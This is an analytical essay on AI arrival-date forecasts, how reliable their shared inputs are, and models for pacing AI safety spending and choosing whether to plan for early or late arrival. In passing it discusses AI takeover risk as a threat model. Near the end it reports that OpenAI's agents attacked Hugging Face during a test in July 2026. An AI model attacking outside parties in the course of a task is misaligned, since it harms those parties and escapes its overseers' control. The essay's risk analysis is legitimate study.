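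Some of the simulators also share data sources. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both take their requirements from Cotra's estimates, and the AI 2027 forecast and the AI Futures Model both start from METR's time horizons. When Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecast for the Automated Coder earlier in April 2026, they listed METR's new version of the measure as their first reason. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 AI models in the old series for that version, and most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error.

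Those margins can be very wide. Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not easily set an upper limit. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at Kokotajlo's rate of four months per doubling. This uncertainty about where the trend stands now carries over to every simulator that uses the measurement.

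### What agreement is worth

Suppose that six forecasts are each typically wrong by four years. If their errors are independent, some forecasts will be too early and others too late, so their average will typically be wrong by only 4 ÷ √6, or about 1.6 years. If they share inputs, their errors tend to go in the same direction. When the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of c, the number of independent forecasts that n of them are worth is

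n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

If the errors of six forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, the forecasts carry only as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and their average is still typically wrong by about 3.7 years. Nobody has measured the correlation between the simulators, so 0.8 is only an illustration. But two of them have shared an error, because Davidson reused Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, which was too slow.

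Modellers are right to use METR's series if it is the best evidence they have. If a model with 8 parameters and a model with 33 both use it and give similar dates, that suggests the extra detail doesn't matter much. But their agreement is very weak evidence that the series itself is a good guide.

Forecasts based on other evidence differ much more. Epoch AI's review of forecasts available in 2022 included an earlier model by Davidson called "semi-informative priors". The model treats AI research as a series of attempts, perhaps starting in 1956, that have all failed so far. It builds on Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success after n failures at 1 ÷ (n + 2). If each year counts as one attempt, 64 failures by 2020 give a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year. But the rule also gives even odds of success on the first attempt, which is far too high for AI, so Davidson's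 version starts lower. It gives an 11% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 20% by 2100, compared with 47% and 78% from Bio Anchors.

Another model in the review estimated what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers had already made, and its median was after 3000. Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each one. Even with half of the weight on Bio Anchors, the average had a median of 2089. The simulators' dates are much closer together, largely because they all extrapolate the recent growth of computing and algorithms. That is probably the better approach, since models based on past failures or counts of discoveries make little use of what AI can already do. But all six simulators assume this approach, so their agreement is not independent evidence for it.

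### Benchmarks and real work

If METR's tasks are a poor guide to real work, every forecast based on them will be wrong in the same way. In November 2026 Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared benchmark time horizons with records of how researchers at OpenAI and Google use AI. He estimated that AI was 80% reliable on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. By his estimates, the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times too long.

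METR's researchers expected part of this gap, because their task lengths are based on generally skilled programmers and a specialist might do the same task up to ten times as fast. If the horizon doubles every four months, the 33-fold gap equals about 20 months of progress. Allowing for a full tenfold difference in speed reduces the gap to three- to fourfold, or seven to eight months.

A forecaster can correct for a constant gap by requiring a longer horizon, as Lifland did in April 2025 with a 20-fold allowance. A growing gap, which Naam found at the 80% level, is more serious because any fixed correction soon becomes too small.

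The latest data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

Those figures suggest that the speed of progress depends on the success rate one chooses. Fitting an S-shaped curve like METR's to each month's two results gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling about every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points are too few for a reliable curve, especially at 80%, which is well outside the range of the data. But the estimate fits Naam's figure and suggests that agents got much better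 at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

The AI 2027 forecast and the AI Futures Model both use 80% horizons. A researcher can get a lot of help from an agent that fails half the time if its mistakes are easy to spot, but a company can't replace its engineers with one. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, had already objected that METR's 50% chart gives little information about reliability and covers only software. He wanted to see results at 95% or 99%.

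OpenAI's records also have weaknesses. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports the company's warning that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers stopped delegating tasks that agents do badly, and it would understate the improvement if they started delegating harder ones. The average also combines very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run and serve models.

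A critic who writes as Mouthy Infidel argued that METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and RE-Bench all showed exponential growth and therefore pointed to very short timelines. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania drew on Naam's argument and one of Naam's charts to reply that such trends can mislead. The three measures share a weakness, since benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer. In real jobs, as Lee pointed out, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the work was good.

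The strongest evidence against Naam is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. It came from inside a company, but its main measurement used benchmark scores, so it doesn't fully answer him. Naam's evidence most weakens forecasts that depend on time horizons. It matters less for METR's eight-parameter model and for the uplift method that Lifland and colleagues preferred by August, although uplift estimates are weakened by their reliance on staff reports.

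### How forecasts have scored

Although benchmarks don't capture everything, AI has improved on them faster than most people predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, included his own predictions, some of which he made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

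| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
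| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, not yet formally validated |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thought that reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have worked well. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

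These misses are not independent either. Todd explained that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who guessed wrong about the trend could underestimate progress on several benchmarks at once. Most of the questions in the table concern well-defined tests or revenue, so Todd's results are compatible with Naam's. AI could beat nearly everyone's expectations on benchmarks while remaining unreliable at everyday research.

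Bio Anchors and the Full Takeoff Model forecast slower progress than has occurred, while *AI 2027* forecast somewhat faster progress. By July 2026, the AI Futures Project put measurable progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the AI Futures Model underestimated AI's effect on research.

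The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a useful comparison because its members could give a date without using any particular model. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

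That condition makes the dates look earlier than they are. An 80% chance of arrival by 2100, half of it before 2050, is only about a 40% chance by 2050. The simulator milestones closest to the panel's are Davidson's, with a median of 2043, and TED-AI, which Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. So the panel and the AI Futures Project disagree by decades even on similar milestones. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown.

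Todd's results are a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, but they don't show by how much. Superforecasters predicted slower progress than experts did on the short-term questions, but gave a slightly earlier date for AGI.

In its 2025 survey, METR asked more specifically whether AI would speed up its own development. It defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and ten superforecasters gave it 8%. When they imagined AI that outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. The sample was small, and METR called the results only suggestive. They also can't be compared directly with the doubling at Anthropic, because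 METR measured that from a later baseline, when progress was already faster.

### Testing inputs and testing dates

A date that passes without the milestone is weak evidence against most simulators. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and Bio Anchors gave 8% for a similar milestone. Suppose someone trusts the two models equally and 2030 passes without transformative AI. The Direct Approach model had given that outcome a 43% chance and Bio Anchors 92%, so the probability that the Direct Approach model is the right one falls from 50% to

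0.43 ÷ (0.43 + 0.92) ≈ 32%

The two forecasts for 2030 differed sevenfold, but the wait has shifted the odds between the models only about two to one.

Growth rates can be checked much sooner. In Crox's comparison, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in the two older models. Over two years, those rates produce gains of 114-fold and 6-fold, a difference that measurement errors are unlikely to hide. Spending, chips and algorithms are also recorded separately, so a modeller can see which input was wrong and correct it without discarding the rest of the model.

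However, growth data do not test a simulator's estimate of how much effective compute the milestone needs. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand even if the simulator predicted every input correctly. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, an error that large moves the date by about three years, or longer if growth slows. The shape of the time horizon trend is just as hard to check before the milestone arrives, and it can move the AI Futures Model's date by two decades.

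## Using arrival dates to set the pace of safety funding

A foundation has to set a budget every year, long before anyone can check whether a forecast was right. Open Philanthropy staff wrote Bio Anchors and the Full Takeoff Model, so the foundation's grants are the obvious place to look for evidence that a timelines model changed how fast a funder spent money.

### What Open Philanthropy has said

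The foundation was interested in AI dates before it had models to forecast them. According to Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, it began funding work on AI risk partly because it thought AI could be transformative. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%. Bio Anchors, the Full Takeoff Model and other reports later examined that claim in more detail. The foundation wrote that it has no institutional view on AI, and its list of key writings does not connect any of the reports with a grant.

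Cotra moved from forecasting towards funding decisions. In *AMA* (2021), an online Q&A, she said she was trying to work out how much risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove, which funders need to know when deciding whether to spend or save. By 2024 she was leading the foundation's technical AI safety grantmaking, according to 80,000 Hours. Her model may well have influenced her grants, but that is an inference from her job.

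People who dealt with the foundation disagree about which views guided its grants. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky complained that timelines that were too long and risk estimates that were too low had been "in control of funding". He recalled staff telling him that views like Cotra's would determine whether MIRI, his research institute, got grants. But a commenter on his post said that many staff expected transformative AI within 30 years, and that most of the safety money went to work aimed at scenarios in which AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous than in the outlook Yudkowsky described. Both accounts rely on memory and concern the outlook behind the grants, not a budget calculated from a model.

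The clearest documented case of timelines affecting the pace of safety funding is recent. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of this grantmaking gave shorter timelines as the first reason for the increase, citing rapid progress in AI, coding agents, AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using AI, but no simulator. The second reason was an expected wave of new donors, whose money would be more useful if organisations had already grown. There is no documented case of a simulator's date setting the amount of funding.

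### Spend now or invest

Several people have built models that take a distribution of arrival dates as an input and calculate a spending plan. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a fund that decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. If the fund has paid for enough research when AGI arrives, it can spend whatever money is left on other good things. If it hasn't, everyone dies. In symbols, the fund tries to maximise

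Σ pₖ × P(X ≤ Rₖ) × log(Wₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability that AGI arrives in decade k, Rₖ is total research spending by then, and Wₖ is the money left over. X is the unknown amount of research that safety requires, so P(X ≤ Rₖ) is the chance that the fund has paid for enough research. The user enters the starting capital, the investment return, and a median and spread for both X and the arrival date.

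A computer has to search for the best plan, but a simpler version shows the trade-off. Ignore the leftover money, and suppose that a dollar of research is equally useful whenever the fund spends it. A dollar spent this year counts whenever AGI arrives. A dollar saved for a year grows to 1 + r dollars, where r is the return, but counts only if AGI has not arrived in the meantime. If h is the chance of arrival during the year, spending now is better when

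(1 − h) × (1 + r) < 1

With a 5% return, the two options are almost equal if h is 5%, while spending now is clearly better if h is 20%.

In the full model, if the median arrival date is ten years away, the fund spends 5% of its capital a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% a year after that. If the median is about 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year. If the median is 100 years away, the fund spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Spending falls after the median date because the arrival distribution has a long tail, which means that the longer the world has gone without AGI, the longer the remaining wait is likely to be.

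The order of these results depends on the timeline, but their size depends heavily on the value assigned to leftover money. When an earlier draft gave that money no value, the fund spent much more each decade, in some cases everything at once. The growth rate also matters. In a comment, the model's author treated the safety field's workforce as the capital and assumed a median arrival of 2050, a workforce at 1% of the required size and a 20% yearly return on recruiting and training. The best plan was then to do nothing but build up the field until 2050.

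### Yearly chances of 5% and 20%

*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026) uses a simpler rule for a single donor. It assumes that money is useless after AGI arrives and leaves out investment returns. A donor who knew that AGI would arrive in year T would give away 1/T of the starting money each year. If the date is uncertain, the amount for year t is the average over the possible dates:

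d(t) = Σ P(T) ÷ T, for every T from t onwards

P(T) is the probability of arrival in year T. If arrival is equally likely in year five and year ten, the donor gives 15% of the starting budget a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

Now suppose that the chance of arrival is h every year. The first year's share comes to

d(1) = h × ln(1/h) ÷ (1 − h)

If AGI doesn't arrive that year, the donor faces the same odds as before, so recalculating gives the same share of whatever money remains.

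| Yearly chance of arrival | Average wait | Share if the wait were certain | Share of remaining money to give each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 5 years | 20% | 40% |

Quadrupling the yearly chance multiplies the share by two and a half. Both shares are well above one divided by the average wait, because early arrivals count most. Half of the 40% comes from the one-in-five chance that AGI arrives in the first year. The early end of a simulator's distribution therefore matters more than its median to a donor who follows this rule.

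Commenters mainly argued about the missing investment return. One thought that specialised AI funds might earn 50% to 100% a year. At 50%, saving is better under the earlier inequality unless the yearly chance of arrival is above 33%, so even a donor with very short timelines might wait. The post's author, who usually assumes 5% after inflation, replied that shares that have done unusually well for three to five years tend to underperform the market afterwards.

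### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model for a single funder that controls all the money for AI safety. The funder can buy research or influence over AI developers. In outline, its capital M and its stock of research R change as follows:

dM/dt = r × M − x − y

dR/dt = x^η × R^α + λ × R

Here x is yearly spending on research and y is yearly spending on influence. The exponent η sets how quickly extra spending loses its effect, α is how much existing research helps or hinders new research, and λ is the rate at which old research gains or loses relevance. Influence follows a similar equation but also gets more expensive as competition grows. The stocks of research and influence combine into "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve as preparedness increases.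 The funder maximises that chance averaged over possible arrival dates, with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes.

Cook thought about each of these default inputs for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". He starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and 8.5% later. He sets η at 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more progress. He also assumes that influence loses half its value in under three years.

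The table shows the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The difficulty levels correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, and improvement is steeper in the easier cases.

| Difficulty of safety | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

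(The article's figures for the two slower hard cases vary by a few points between passages.) All of these rates are above 3% a year, Cook and Corlouer's upper estimate of the field's spending rate at the time.

Whether a harder problem calls for faster spending depends on the timeline. If time is short, the funder must spend at once to have much chance of getting past the flat start of the S-shaped curve. If it has decades, it can let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part.

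Their article includes a stripped-down version with only research. If each unit of research also adds equally to the chance of success, and the yearly chance of arrival h is constant, the best plan is to spend a fixed share of capital every year:

share = (h − η × r) ÷ (1 − η)

The next table applies this formula to returns and values of η that Cook considered plausible.

| Yearly return (r) | η | Share to spend if h is 5% | Share to spend if h is 20% |
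|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 5% | 26% |
| 8.5% | 0.3 | 3.5% | 25% |
| 8.5% | 0.6 | Keep saving | 37% |
| 20% | 0.3 | Keep saving | 20% |

If AGI is likely to arrive soon, the funder should spend quickly regardless of the other inputs. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given year, whether the funder should spend anything yet depends on the return and η.

Uncertainty about those inputs also changes the full model's result. When Cook drew nearly all of them at random, the best fixed rate was only 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. This version lets the funder spend some money at the last minute if it is warned that AGI is close, and Cook thought the rates would probably be higher without that feature.

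Cook (2022) then asked how much a funder would gain from better timelines. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* compares a median arrival date of 2027 with one of 2039. A funder that went from almost certain of the later date to almost certain of the earlier one, and changed its plan accordingly, increased its discounted chance of success by up to 40%. The opposite change increased it by about 20%. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the early date made almost no difference. Cook also pointed out that the field was spending too slowly even for the later date, so a funder could justify spending more without deciding which date was right.

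### How fast a field can grow

In Cook and Corlouer's model, money becomes research immediately. In practice, organisations need time to hire people and make plans, which is one of Coefficient Giving's arguments for spending early. Coefficient Giving's own main constraint is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), which the foundation's staff wrote to recruit colleagues, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, the money would usually go unspent for another year. As their timelines shortened, staff put more effort into founding new organisations, which takes far more of their time per dollar than judging applications. They closed one of their calls for proposals to free up time for this.

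One commenter doubted that staff time was the limit and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. A grantmaker replied that some groups wanted a wider range of donors, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet the foundation's standard. They disagreed about diminishing returns, and a better forecast of AGI would not resolve that.

Donors who agree that AGI may come soon can still recommend very different rates of giving. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* (2026) reports that the philosopher Will MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away about 5% of its budget before the end of 2029, because its investments could grow enormously and AI could later do much of the charitable work. The reply recommends 30% to 50% instead, arguing that other donors also hold AI shares, so a donor who waits would be a small part of a much larger pool, and that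 people may have little control left by the time AI can do the work. Both sides were planning for very rapid progress in AI, so their disagreement comes almost entirely from other assumptions.

### Choosing the arrival date

The spending models treat the arrival date as fixed. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asked which date would be best if people could choose it. He wanted to minimise total existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. If the risks are independent,

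total risk = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a is the risk from superintelligent AI when it arrives and b is the risk from everything else before then. McAleese guessed that a would have been 50% in 2022 and would fall by one percentage point with each year of safety research. Delay lowers a but raises b, because people spend longer without an aligned superintelligence to protect them.

He divided the other dangers into two kinds. State risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, build up steadily for as long as the world is exposed to them. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, he put these at about 0.003 percentage points a year, 1/300 of what a year of safety research would remove. Step risks come all at once, when somebody develops a dangerous technology. He put step risks other than AI at about 8% for the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI.

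McAleese's rule was to delay AI if the other risks add less than one percentage point a year. His figures support waiting more strongly than this rule does, because another catastrophe changes the outcome only if AI would have gone well. When a is 50%, the break-even yearly risk is about 2%. The 8% is less than 0.1 points a year if spread evenly over the century, but it may not be. He thought speeding up AI might reduce total risk if the other step risks were larger than AI's or were growing. A delay could also let chips become so cheap that many careless groups could build superintelligence.

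The arrival date has a large effect in this model, where AI risk is 45% if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and 29% if it arrives in 2043. The speed of safety research matters just as much, but McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year is a guess, and it assumes that progress depends only on time. If extra funding had doubled the rate from the start, the risks for those two dates would be 40% and 8%. If research instead removed 2% of the remaining risk each year, because the easiest problems are solved first, AI risk would still be 18% after 50 years, while McAleese's constant rate would have reduced it to zero.

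The best date also depends on whose interests count. A working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist, many of whom superintelligence might save from dying. He found that for them, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. With many of his settings, the best plan was to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, although he warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A funder who expected such a pause would have reason to save some money for it. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the value of the best plan rose by 56% when the funder had a year's warning and could spend a fifth of its money during that year.

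## Whether to plan for early or late arrival

A foundation can spread its budget over many years, but someone choosing a job or launching a campaign often has to prepare for one arrival date more than another. The most probable date may be the wrong one to prepare for, because the same effort can do much more good in a less likely scenario. Leverage is the amount of good that a given effort does if AI arrives at a given time, so

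value of preparing for a scenario = probability of the scenario × leverage in it

Suppose early arrival has a 30% chance and late arrival 70%. Preparing for early arrival is worth more only if that effort would do more than 2.33 times (70 ÷ 30) as much good if arrival is early as the same effort preparing for late arrival would do if arrival is late.

| Chance of early arrival | Leverage advantage that early arrival needs |
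|---|---|
| 10% | 9x |
| 20% | 4x |
| 30% | 2.33x |
| 45% | 1.22x |
| 60% | 0.67x |

When the chance of early arrival rises from 30% to 60%, the leverage advantage needed to justify planning for it falls by a factor of 3.5. A revised forecast can therefore reverse a decision even if estimates of leverage stay the same.

Most plans do some good whether AI arrives early or late. Suppose a campaign for emergency safety rules does 6 units of good if AI arrives early and 1 if it arrives late, while a new university course does 1 if early and 3 if late. With a 30% chance of early arrival and a 70% chance of late arrival, the campaign's expected good is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5 units and the course's is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4. The campaign is slightly better, even though late arrival is more than twice as likely.

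### Where effort does more good

The usual argument for planning for early arrival is that if AI arrives within two years, few people will have had time to work on its safety and most governments will have done little to prepare. Anyone already working on safety would therefore account for a larger share of the total effort. They would also be in a familiar world, with today's companies and much the same technology. Many have contacts at the leading AI companies, which would help less if a government took over AI development or China took the lead.

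Preparing too late is also a worse mistake than preparing too early. A group of 100 people might think AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten. If half of them prepare for each date and AI hasn't arrived after five years, all of them can then prepare for the later date. That date would get 750 person-years of preparation, and the early one only 250. To give each date 500, all 100 people would have to spend the first five years preparing for the early one. This reasoning fails for work that can't be postponed. If nobody starts building a safety research community in China until the early date has passed, it may not be ready even if AI takes ten years to arrive.

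Late arrival leaves more time for the workforce and funding to grow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that the effective altruism community, which does much of the work on AI safety, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. The good those resources do would probably grow by less, because governments and other donors would also have had more time to act and might have taken the best opportunities.

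Two people who accept the same forecast may still choose opposite plans if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks AI will probably go well may expect most of the remaining danger to come from unusually fast arrivals, and should prepare for those. Someone who thinks an early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster may find that no amount of work changes the odds much, and should concentrate on later dates, when success is possible.

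### The value of what is saved

Forethought argues that people who compare leverage usually leave out part of the calculation. They ask how much they can lower the risk of AI taking over, but not how good the future would be if it didn't:

benefit = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

The note compares 2035, 2045 and the end of 2027 as dates for fully automated AI research. Two people, Mia and Will, each estimate the chance that a world without an AI takeover also avoids several other problems. Each probability assumes that the world has avoided the problems in the table rows above it.

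| Probability | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough of the people with power have good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
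| People do not fix their values too soon or fail to bargain with one another | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future (product, as published) | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

In the first row, the total risk is lowest for 2035 because Mia expects later arrival to reduce the danger from the United States but increase the danger from China. She puts the chance that a small group seizes power in a dominant United States at 22% if AI arrives in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045, because slower progress gives institutions time to respond. She puts the chance that China gains a decisive lead at 10%, 30% and 50% on the same dates, and thinks extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time.

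By these estimates, the future is worth 29% more (Mia) or 54% more (Will) if AI arrives in 2035 instead of 2027. If the odds of early versus late arrival are 30 to 70, the odds alone justify preparing for early arrival only if doing so reduces takeover risk more than 2.33 times as much as preparing for late arrival would. Including the difference in the future's value raises that threshold to 3.0 times on Mia's figures and 3.6 times on Will's. Someone who could lower the risk by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 would have to lower it by at least three points if AI arrives in 2027 to justify preparing for the earlier date.

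These estimates could easily change, and the two forecasters say that on another day they might have ranked 2027 highest. Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason that early arrival is worth less, but the first row raises the value of 2035 relative to 2027 by only 5% for Mia and 8% for Will. Most of the difference comes from the third and fourth rows, where Mia calls her own figures "illegible guesses". Her published total for 2045 also looks slightly wrong, since her four probabilities multiply to 0.16. The forecasters' case for including the value of the future in the calculation is much stronger than their ranking of the dates.

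Some work aims to improve a future without an AI takeover, for example by preventing coups that use AI. Its expected benefit depends on the chance of avoiding a takeover. If that chance were 50% with early arrival and 80% with late arrival, the same improvement would be worth 1.6 times as much in the late case. Forethought thinks the chance rises with time, though it acknowledges that today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing, and later kinds of AI might not learn this way.

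The note therefore advises experienced researchers and policymakers who want to prevent a takeover to lean towards planning for early arrival, because they can start work at once. It advises funders to lean towards 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, and a slower takeoff might let them pay for large amounts of AI labour to do safety research. People trying to improve the longer-term future are advised to lean tentatively towards 2045. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, read the same situation differently and decided to scale up quickly, although paying for organisations to grow now also helps if AI arrives in 2035.

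### Planning across the whole range

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks choosing between early and late dates is usually a mistake. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

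Ord points out that even forecasters known for short timelines have wide ranges. When Ord wrote, before the November forecasts, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Planning only for the likeliest term would mean ignoring 65% of the possibilities. Work aimed at the current term would need only just over 1.25 times the leverage to be worth more than work aimed at the next.

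He advises giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments and academics do too little of this. People who already work on AI safety may do too much, to the point of betting on early arrival instead of hedging against it. By 2035 the leading companies and the technology may have changed completely, so he wants some plans that don't depend on who runs today's laboratories. He also warns against claims that would discredit the field if AI took longer to arrive.

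Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he expects to take about five years from starting work to influencing people. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Safety work may also be worth more now than later, when more people will be doing it, which is another reason to discount slow projects. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, Ord guesses that it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for both effects. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose much of its value and still be the better choice.

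An individual usually has to commit to one project, while a community can divide its people among many. Suppose that each doubling of the number of people preparing for a scenario adds the same amount of good. The community does best when the share of people preparing for early arrival is

share = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the probability of early arrival, and a and b are the leverage of effort under early and late arrival. With p at 30% and equal leverage, 30% of people should prepare for early arrival. If effort does 2.33 times as much good under early arrival, the share rises to half, and at 3.5 times it rises to 60%. Above 2.33 times, early arrival therefore deserves most of the effort, but not all of it. If everyone made the same calculation and switched to preparing for early arrival, the first person to switch back would do an unusually large amount of good.

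The formula doesn't determine who should do which work. Someone with a senior job at an AI company can act within months, while a school student may need a decade to gain any influence. The two can both be right to prepare for different dates even if they share a forecast.

### After the November forecasts

METR's report on Anthropic challenged these arguments. When Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for automated AI research to 2027, they called for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on track to make such an AI share human goals, and that China could probably steal the method for training it.

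Nikola Jurkovic, who worked with Lifland on the *AI 2027* coding forecast, gave the most specific advice. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) gave a median arrival date for superintelligence of perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He thought most non-technical people in AI safety were pursuing plans unlikely to produce results in the next 6 to 12 months. He recommended that they instead press AI companies or the state of California for a pause or strict limits on the pace of development. He would add the federal government to that list if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

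Paul Christiano supports a pause even though he doesn't think the earliest scenario is the most likely. He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to a summary by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Zvi quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He wants action now because the ability to slow down later has to be built first. For example, if a company with weak security created a very powerful AI and then delayed releasing it, somebody might steal it. In his lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano therefore recommends slowing down until companies and governments have the security and oversight to stop when it matters most. Whether a one-in-three chance justifies this depends on how much leverage people have over the outcome,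 and he thinks they will have a great deal in the next few months.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used a different test. He considered a plan bad if it needed more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it assumed that everything would happen in 2027 and had no fallback. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. But he had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it were built that year, so few options besides gaining time meet his first condition.

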